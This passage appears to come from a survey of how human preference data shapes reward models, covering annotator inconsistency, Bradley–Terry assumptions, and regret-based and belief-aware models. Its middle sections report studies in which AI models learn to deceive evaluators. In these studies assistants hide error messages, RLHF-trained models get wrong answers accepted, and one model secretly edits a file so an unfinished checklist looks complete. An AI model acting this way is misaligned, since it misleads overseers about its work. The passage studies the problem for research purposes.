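Another test checks whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent. None of these tests detects an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because such an annotator's answers are stable. To find differences of interpretation, a developer has to interview annotators or check statistically whether some groups treat a question differently from others.

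The types have no sharp boundaries. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are the hardest to tell apart, since both can make a person answer the same question differently on two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues look at the content and call a response a non-attitude if they can think of no reason to prefer one answer over another. They also accept that people probably do have stable preferences in the many annotation tasks that involve clear differences in quality.

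### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

PRISM's participants also scored responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so in the others the person may have had a reason to change the score. (They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of similar pairs, but that figure seems to come from a separate pool of about 44,000 pairs.)

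The researchers looked more closely at the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The average gap between a person's scores was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

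The repeated scores are good evidence that scores are unstable, but the classification is weaker evidence about why. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from the rule that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. The researchers also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57 per cent is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

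PRISM's participants scored several models' responses side by side, so the same plain greeting could reasonably score high next to poor replies and low next to better ones. Scores may therefore be less stable than choices between responses, which developers use to train most reward models.

### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people were asked to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts.

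A single researcher judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. On these, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and one person gave them 100 and 0. In each of the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be worse, but 8 per cent of the time a person rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the other. Some of these apparent inconsistencies may be disagreements with the researcher's judgments.

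According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. This would mean that unstable answers distort the result instead of cancelling out, so the study's design deserves a close look.

Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they computed

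$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. To see the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

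These details don't support the abstract's wording. Removing the inconsistent half flips 17 labels, or 11.3 per cent. The 18.6 per cent looks like the two sets of flips added together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. The 13 points are the distance between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably also flip the labels of some prompts near the threshold, but Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for that.

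The measure itself is a bigger problem. It is calculated from ratings of *different* prompts on the same theme, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose one annotator gives about 90 to anything that mentions self-harm, while another rates five such prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous each one is. If their ratings are equally spread out overall, the second annotator counts as less consistent, despite having read the prompts more carefully. The first also gives higher ratings on average, so the negative correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating (−0.65) may partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge case by case.

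Li and colleagues see structure in the disagreement in the same ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. By themselves, these traits explain only about 2 per cent of the variance, or 7 per cent if the analysis includes combinations of traits. The PluriHarms data show that wording affects harm ratings, but not that the more permissive annotators lacked real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would produce a better reward model.

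### A weak preference or no preference

A defender of standard practice can accept that people waver. On this view, an annotator who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a random utility model correctly represents as a utility gap of 1.10.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences. They agree that when an annotator's answers vary because legitimate considerations weigh more on some occasions than on others, the frequency of each answer is informative and training on it can be defensible. They reject the reply for non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference to reveal, and for variation that depends on things a reward model should not learn, such as surface wording or response order.

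Their first exception is less damaging than it sounds. An annotator who tosses a coin splits evenly between A and B, so the model records a gap of zero, which is a fair description of having no preference. Pooling this person's answers with other people's does cause a problem. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose A nine times in ten and the rest toss coins. A then gets 74 per cent of the choices and stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. If coin-tossers are more common on difficult topics, the reward model will understate how much the choice between answers on those topics matters to people who do have a view.

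The second exception can reverse the order. Suppose the 40 per cent with no view pick the longer response, B, four times in five, while everyone else picks A three times in five. A then gets only 44 per cent of the choices, even though the people with a view tend to prefer it.

Even the 75 per cent depends on which contexts the developer samples. An annotator might pick A 90 per cent of the time under one set of instructions and 60 per cent under another. A project using only the first set would record a gap of 2.20, and one using only the second would record 0.41. The random utility model describes each project's data correctly, but neither gap measures the strength of the preference independently of the instructions.

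Developers could add more parameters for noise, such as one for each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this would treat all four types as different amounts of noise, when they need different remedies. That seems right when the cause is a confusing instruction, because a statistical correction can't make the instruction clearer. It is less convincing for known distortions. For example, developers can show responses in random order so that the order doesn't systematically favour either one, and they don't have to classify anyone's answers to do this.

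### How often people agree

The most direct way to check whether a preference is stable is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They chose the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The 59 per cent represents 17 matches out of only 29 comparisons, and choosing at random would often produce a rate that high.

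If we ignore ties and treat every pair as equally hard, people who repeat their choice 68 per cent of the time must pick their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. That corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

Different people seem to agree with each other about as often. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73 per cent of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 per cent agreement on 300 comparisons and gives 60 to 75 per cent as the usual range.

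If annotators on these projects wavered as much as the ten returning participants did, wavering alone could account for most of the disagreement between them. Results from ten people doing a different task can't establish that it does, but the possibility means that a 73 per cent agreement rate is no evidence of lasting differences in taste.

Clearer criteria may help annotators agree. The annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025) judged each pair by a specific written criterion instead of general helpfulness, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.70. Some of that agreement comes from selection, because the researchers dropped 23 per cent of the samples for criteria that were too vague or too specific, and another 15 per cent because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

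People may also fail to recognise which response they have just chosen. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected response had. They saw only one response on that page and may have forgotten the other, so this doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. Some explanations still fitted the response they had really chosen.

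Wu also trained reward models on public data after flipping some of the labels. Flipping about 16 per cent of them halved the average reward gap in a small model, while a larger model needed about 33 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of the labels were flipped. The Bradley–Terry loss should shrink the gap by roughly this much, since flipping 16 per cent of the labels turns a 90–10 split into 77–23, which cuts the gap from 2.20 to 1.22. Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm and nearly destroyed the signal. People probably waver most on those pairs, but a wavering annotator would reverse only some of the labels, whereas Wu reversed them all.

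### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what annotators disagree about in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together hold about 22,000 pairs of responses. At least three people had judged each pair. The researchers set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Among the rest, they found annotators preferring opposite responses in cases that made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. They then labelled the causes by hand in a sample of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. The most common were:

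| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

For example, annotators disagreed over whether the answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces should be 356 words long or 53. They also disagreed over the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", where one model described itself as a server and another replied with a command prompt. Another 20 per cent of disagreements in MultiPref were about which of two refusals was better.

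Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and unclear tasks, and that it is a mistake to treat them as simple noise. The table supports the claim about noise better than the claim about causes. It shows that annotators disagreed about features that people could sensibly disagree about, but each annotator judged a pair only once. Someone who picked the 53-word answer may always prefer short answers, or may have been in a hurry and would pick the long one on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues would call the first a genuine preference and the second a constructed one. Researchers could distinguish them only by asking the same people further questions.

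### Preferences and values

A stable preference can still be the wrong thing to aim for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the name "preferentist" for the view that preferences represent human values adequately and that an AI system should satisfy them. They criticize this view but acknowledge its strengths. The assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences has been enormously successful in economics, and a utility or reward function summarizes those preferences compactly and extends to new choices. People's choices are also evidence about their values, since it's reasonable to expect values to influence choices.

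Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons. Two annotators might choose the same response, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. Their data would be identical, but they would choose differently on a prompt where the honest answer is unkind. People construct preferences from concepts such as honesty and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

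Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preferentist who models reward as a weighted sum of features such as honesty and kindness assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may find neither option better and also deny that they are equally good. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. If such people split evenly, it gives both options the same reward, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. A slight improvement to one option would distinguish the two groups, because indifferent people would then choose it, while people who were torn may well remain torn.

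They propose modelling a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. For AI, they suggest aiming for standards that suit a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate. The difficulty remains, because developers would still need evidence of what people agree to, and people can also answer questions about principles without having an opinion.

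*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection, that preferences record the result of moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so a dispute about values looks like a difference in taste. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, for example, annotators disagreed about the length of the necklace answer and about whether a model should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The dataset records both as a split between two responses. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", goes further and argues that even coherent, legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction.

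*Justice After Identity* (2026) takes the middle position that preferences are evidence relevant to alignment but not its final standard. This position is the most defensible because it uses the information in people's choices without treating every choice as decisive. But it requires something else to check those choices against. Lambert mentions one candidate from the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. People also make ordinary mistakes that lead them to choose badly by their own standards, but this is a separate problem from whether they have a preference at all.

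### When AI changes what people want

The dispute so far assumes that people's values stay the same while someone measures them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating preferences as static, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) focuses on how they change. It describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, with change in every layer. Some of this change comes from choosing: people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Annotation could therefore create some of the preferences it is meant to record. Wu cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

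An assistant that someone uses every day has far more opportunity to shape that person's preferences than a single annotation task does. Suppose a user at first prefers answers that explain the reasoning, but comes to prefer bare conclusions after a year with an assistant that gives only those. A developer who then has the user compare the two styles will find that the assistant matches what the user wants. The developer would get the same result if the user had wanted bare conclusions from the start. Collecting new comparisons keeps the reward model up to date, but it can't show whether the assistant adapted to the preference or caused it.

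Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time. They accept some influence, noting that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. Their conditions for acceptable influence include that it should not be manipulative and that people should endorse the resulting values on reflection. The second condition is hard to check, because a year with the assistant may also have shaped what the user endorses.

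## What if people's choices do not serve their goals?

A person can have a clear, stable goal and still make choices that don't serve it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that restocks a kitchen by learning what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos and can't resist them, so they buy only small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

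Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The developer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, but must infer it from records of behaviour alone. They compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert an echo's return time into a distance, given the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring mental states from behaviour similarly requires an account of how people come to act as they do, and collecting more behavioural data doesn't provide one.

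Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders the main feed learns from what users engage with. It ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. People choose new friends more deliberately, and the algorithm that suggests them did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed algorithm had apparently learned users' quick clicking habits as if they were preferences.

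Expert judgements have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They know of no algorithm trained on radiologists' readings that corrects for this, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. The Bradley–Terry loss also has no variable for how long a rater has been working.

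A choice also doesn't show why the person made it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) add in *From Weights to Words* that a standard Bradley–Terry model starts out treating all possible reasons as equally plausible. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, for example, the model initially treats alphabetical order as just as plausible a reason as class size.

### Separating wants from errors

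*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot solve the inversion problem. The paper describes a person by two unknowns, a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour). Many combinations of reward and planner fit the person's behaviour, even when an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

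Take an annotator who chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time:

| What the annotator wants | How they choose | Predicted choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, by a gap of 1.10 | They usually pick the response they want | 75% |
| Neither response | Habit favours A | 75% |
| B, by a gap of 1.10 | They usually pick the response they don't want | 75% |

In the formula with a consistency factor $k$, the last row corresponds to $k = -1$ with the sign of the gap reversed. The same reversal works for every pair at once. Any reward fits the observed behaviour, because a planner can always ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever policy a developer trains on such evidence, some possible reward makes it lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

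Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when there are too many, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. A few extra lines turn that behaviour into "this person wants exactly what they do", so this explanation is never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds only a few lines. A realistic explanation has to specify the strength of every bias. It would have to account for, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

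The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by argument, and program length depends somewhat on the programming language. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. In any reasonable language, an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Nobody, including Armstrong and Mindermann, believes that annotators systematically choose what they don't want. That confidence must rest on shared assumptions that people did not get from behaviour alone, because people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

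Knowing how a person makes decisions might help an observer infer what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. These two rewards are exact opposites, but her decision procedure would differ. If she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. But an observer who can see the procedure still has to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

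### Assumptions that make inference possible

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. This normative assumption determines that responses chosen more often get higher rewards rather than lower ones, but it doesn't remove systematic errors from the inferred reward. Suppose annotators favor longer answers for reasons they would reject on reflection, so that the log-odds of choosing the longer answer equal the true reward gap plus a constant bias. Comparisons between a long and a short answer can identify only the sum. If the sum is 1.10, the long answer could be 1.10 better with no bias, 0.40 better with a bias of 0.70, or 0.40 worse with a bias of 1.50.

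To separate the two parts, a developer needs other evidence and a reason to trust it more. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end, and correction matters most for content on which the two diverge. They also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learning how their answers relate to behaviour, and applying that relation to a much larger dataset. Search engines have long made a similar correction. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top results partly because they look there first, so ranking algorithms discount those clicks.

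These methods assume, plausibly, that slower or more explicit answers are closer to the goal. They also need a mathematical model of the bias. For example, annotators with one minute might pick the longer answer 70 per cent of the time, and annotators with five minutes might pick it 60 per cent. The figure for an annotator with a whole day might be 58 per cent, or 50, or 35. The data stop at five minutes, so a developer has to assume the shape of the curve beyond that. Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychology mostly predicts the direction of such effects and rarely their size.

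### Judging what seems to have happened

People also choose badly because they are wrong about the facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates this cause by assuming a single annotator, with a fixed reward and ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, who cannot see everything the AI system did. The paper calls this partial observability. For example, an assistant that browses the web or runs commands does much of its work out of view, and the person sees a final message or a log.

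The annotator sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, a probability for each sequence of events $s$ that might lie behind it. They then judge the observation by its expected reward under that belief:

$$r_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, r(s), \qquad P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{obs}}(o_1) - r_{\text{obs}}(o_2)\big).$$

Standard training assumes that the annotator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent reward, $r_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy learns to produce whatever looks best to the annotator.

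Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one 0. In one case the assistant failed, but its report makes success look 80 per cent likely. In another it succeeded, but a messy log makes success look only 60 per cent likely. The failure therefore has an apparent reward of 0.8 and the success 0.6. Annotators choose the failure only 55 per cent of the time, but a policy trained on their choices with $\beta = 0.1$, from a reference model that produces the two equally often, will produce the failure 7.4 times as often as the success. Adding annotators who see the same reports and form the same beliefs won't fix this, because they will favour the failure at the same rate.

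Lang and colleagues define two kinds of misjudgement. The overestimation error is how far the apparent reward exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. In the example, the annotator overestimates the failure by 0.8 and underestimates the success by 0.4. Averaged over everything a policy does,

$$\text{apparent reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}.$$

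A policy that looks best can have a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward than the policy that is truly best. If so, by the equation, people must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, since the policy looks better partly because people overrate it more. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, since the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their proof covers settings where each course of events always produces the same observation. It also applies to DPO, because DPO fits the same choices.

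Both can arise when an assistant has to install a graphics package and can hide any error messages with a short addition to the command. If the log is silent, the annotator doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the package or hid a failure. In this example, a skipped installation has a reward of 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, since hidden errors are harder to fix. If the annotator thinks one in ten silent logs comes from a hidden failure, a silent log has an apparent reward of −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible error message. Hiding errors has a lower apparent reward than showing them only if the annotator thinks more than five in six silent logs come from hidden failures.

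Suspicious annotators also cause problems. In a companion example, a successful installation is silent by default, but the assistant can turn on a detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the annotator suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to print the log. With a trusting annotator, who assumes that silence means success, it learns to skip the installation altogether.

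"Deceptive" here describes the effect on people and doesn't imply that the model intends it. The effect also depends on people having outdated beliefs about the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing the log. But real annotators form their expectations from earlier models, and training then changes the model.

### Approval without accuracy

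*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a well-known early case from 2017. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's computer program, or its answer to a question about a long passage, was correct. They compared these judgments with the known correct answers, before and after standard RLHF. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points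 on the programs. If half of the answers to the questions were wrong both before and after training, the 24.1-point increase alone would raise overall approval of the answers by 12 points.

The trained models' programs often passed the tests that evaluators thought to write but failed others, and they were harder to read. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The result fits the equation above, in which approval can rise without accuracy rising only if people overrate bad work more or underrate good work less. But the models were fairly small and the evaluators were hurried, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about current systems or about annotators who can run a full set of tests.

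In other experiments, the model can change what the evaluator sees. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a language model edited a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. The evaluator was simulated, so the experiment shows that training can reward such behaviour, but not how often it would deceive people.

### Modelling what annotators believe

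If the problem comes from crediting the annotator's judgement to the wrong events, one fix is to credit it to the events the annotator had in mind. When someone approves of the robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping. A developer who knew why they approved could reward actual grasping.

The earlier example works out neatly. The annotators chose the report that looked 80 per cent likely to be a success over the one that looked 60 per cent likely, with log-odds of 0.2. If the developer knows those two beliefs, then

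$$0.2 = (0.8 - 0.6)\,\big[r(\text{success}) - r(\text{failure})\big],$$

so success is worth 1 more than failure. The annotators preferred the failure, and their choices still reveal that they want success. To use this reward in training, the developer also needs some way to tell which tasks actually succeeded.

Knowing the annotator's beliefs isn't always enough to infer the reward. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the annotator thinks both equally likely, we can infer only the average reward of the two from their choices. An average of 1.5 fits a reward of 2 for the clean installation and 1 for the one with hidden errors, but it also fits −97 for the first and 100 for the second. A policy trained on the second pair of rewards would hide errors whenever it could. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity"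 to mean the set of changes to the reward that would not alter any choice. Some of the rewards this ambiguity allows lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated annotator in four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found it in three versions, but in the fourth, the assistant hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases too, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

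Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about features. The features of a program might include whether it runs, how simple it is and whether it contains a security hole. The program's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the annotator cares about it. The annotator estimates this reward from the features they believe the program has, which may differ from the ones it actually has.

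Suppose an annotator rates a program 1 because it appears to run without faults, but they have missed a security hole. If they never notice a hole in any program, the developer can't tell from the ratings how they feel about holes, and a reward that favours holes fits the data perfectly. But suppose they also give −4 to a second program that runs and has a hole they do notice. The difference shows that a hole lowers the rating by 5, so the developer can correct the first rating from 1 to −4. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features people believe they see vary enough across the examples to span the combinations that can really occur. This works even if the annotator misreads some examples, as long as the developer knows how they read them.

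That condition is demanding. Lang and Forré propose to meet it with a capable language model, whose internal representations would stand in for a program's real features. The same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would stand in for the features an annotator believes are present. The match need not be exact, as long as some linear translation turns the model's features into the annotator's, for both the facts and the beliefs. They call the simulation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the text internally. They have not tested it. The proposal also creates a new difficulty, because the developer would have to trust one AI system to identify where another is fooling people.

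Lang and colleagues mention cheaper options. A developer could pay annotators to inspect a few tasks completely and combine those judgements with many quick ones, or let annotators question the policy about what it did. Questioning helps only if the policy answers truthfully, and training it on annotators' approval doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Judging after the consequences

Annotators' beliefs matter less if they see an outcome before giving a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) by training chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the advice immediately and so has to predict how it will turn out. The chatbot's claims influence that prediction, so it can earn a high rating by telling a shopper that a product has a feature it lacks. In the hindsight version, the evaluator first sees a plausible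 outcome of following the advice, such as the shopper discovering that the feature is missing.

Ordinary RLHF produced chatbots whose ratings overstated how useful they were. Hindsight training produced more useful advice with both PPO and DPO, and human evaluations confirmed this. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes, which avoids waiting weeks for each rating. They argue mathematically that the benefit remains even if the simulation comes from the chatbot's own model of the world, because the rating no longer depends on what the chatbot told the user. But the simulation may still be inaccurate, and a consequence it leaves out, such as a subtle flaw in a course, still won't lower the rating.

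Ratings given in hindsight can favour success over failure even if some failures remain hidden. In the earlier example, the failed task had an apparent reward of 0.8 and the successful one 0.6. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of such failures are discovered before rating and rated 0, while the other ratings stay the same. Failures then average $0.8(1-q)$, which is below 0.6 if more than a quarter of them are discovered. If a more convincing report raised the apparent reward of failure to 0.95, that threshold would rise to about 37 per cent.

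Judging by results also has a weakness, because results depend partly on luck. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant at random and the meal happens to be excellent, a high rating after the meal rewards a poor decision. The luck averages out over many ratings, but in any single comparison the annotator has to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

### Outcomes or decisions

Researchers who study robots and games have argued about which of these people actually do. The usual assumption, from Christiano and colleagues onwards, is that someone comparing two clips adds up the reward earned during each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how close the behaviour came to the best possible decisions. They measure the distance by regret, which is how much achievable reward the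 actions gave up:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end})\big].$$

Here $V$ is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position. This version applies when actions have predictable results. The general version handles chance by removing the effect of luck, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one count as the same decision.

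In the simplest example, a character in a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away. Both earn −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have zero regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the character took two steps and now needs two more to get back. With ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time. In another example, a clip of a car speeding towards a wall has a higher total reward than a clip of a car that has just scraped past it, because the first clip ends before the crash.

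Choices based on regret also reveal more about the reward. In a maze where every step has the same reward, clips of equal length have equal totals. Under the usual model, people's choices between them therefore split evenly, whether each step subtracts a point or adds one. Yet the best policy is to head straight for the exit in the first case and to stay in the maze in the second. Choices based on regret differ between the two cases. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

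They then collected choices from people in a grid world whose rewards the researchers had set. The regret model predicted these choices better than the usual model, and the rewards it inferred led to better policies. Setting the rewards let the researchers check the inferred ones against the true ones, which is impossible with ordinary preference data. Setting the rewards also made the test easier for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise a good decision, though they may not be able to when judging a complicated proof or an unfamiliar legal strategy.

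If people judge by regret and a developer fits the usual model, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. A policy that always takes the action with the highest learned score will still do well, since the best action scores zero and all others score below it. Choosing actions to maximize the total score over time is riskier. Adding a constant to every step's score does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the learned scores may include one. If that constant is positive and large enough, a policy gets a higher total by continuing than by finishing.

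For single chatbot replies, the dispute makes little practical difference. Two complete responses to the same prompt start from the same position and leave no further reward to earn, so regret equals a constant minus the reward, and both models predict the same choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes a similar point about training that treats each response as a single step. The models' predictions can differ when annotators compare unfinished work by AI agents. One agent may have produced more visible output, while another has spent the same time finding a fault that would have made the project fail.

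The same paper tries changing how people answer instead of changing the model. In one experiment, the researchers showed participants the totals or regrets for each clip. In another, they trained participants to judge by one standard, and in a third, they changed only the wording of the question. All of these moved choices towards the intended standard, although rewording had a significant effect only for some combinations of standard and setting. Showing people the figures is a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training and rewording are practical, but the developer must first decide which standard people should use.

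## What does one reward model learn from people who disagree?

Even when annotators know exactly what they want and choose accordingly, their choices can mislead a reward model because they want different things. The model gives each response one score, so training has to combine everyone's choices into a single ranking. Few developers pick a rule for combining them, so they use the one implicit in the Bradley–Terry loss, which matches a well-known voting rule called the Borda count.

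### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, since developers pool comparisons from many people and give the reward model only the prompt and the responses. The definition also covers one person's passing moods, false beliefs and lapses of attention, so hidden context affects nearly all preference data.

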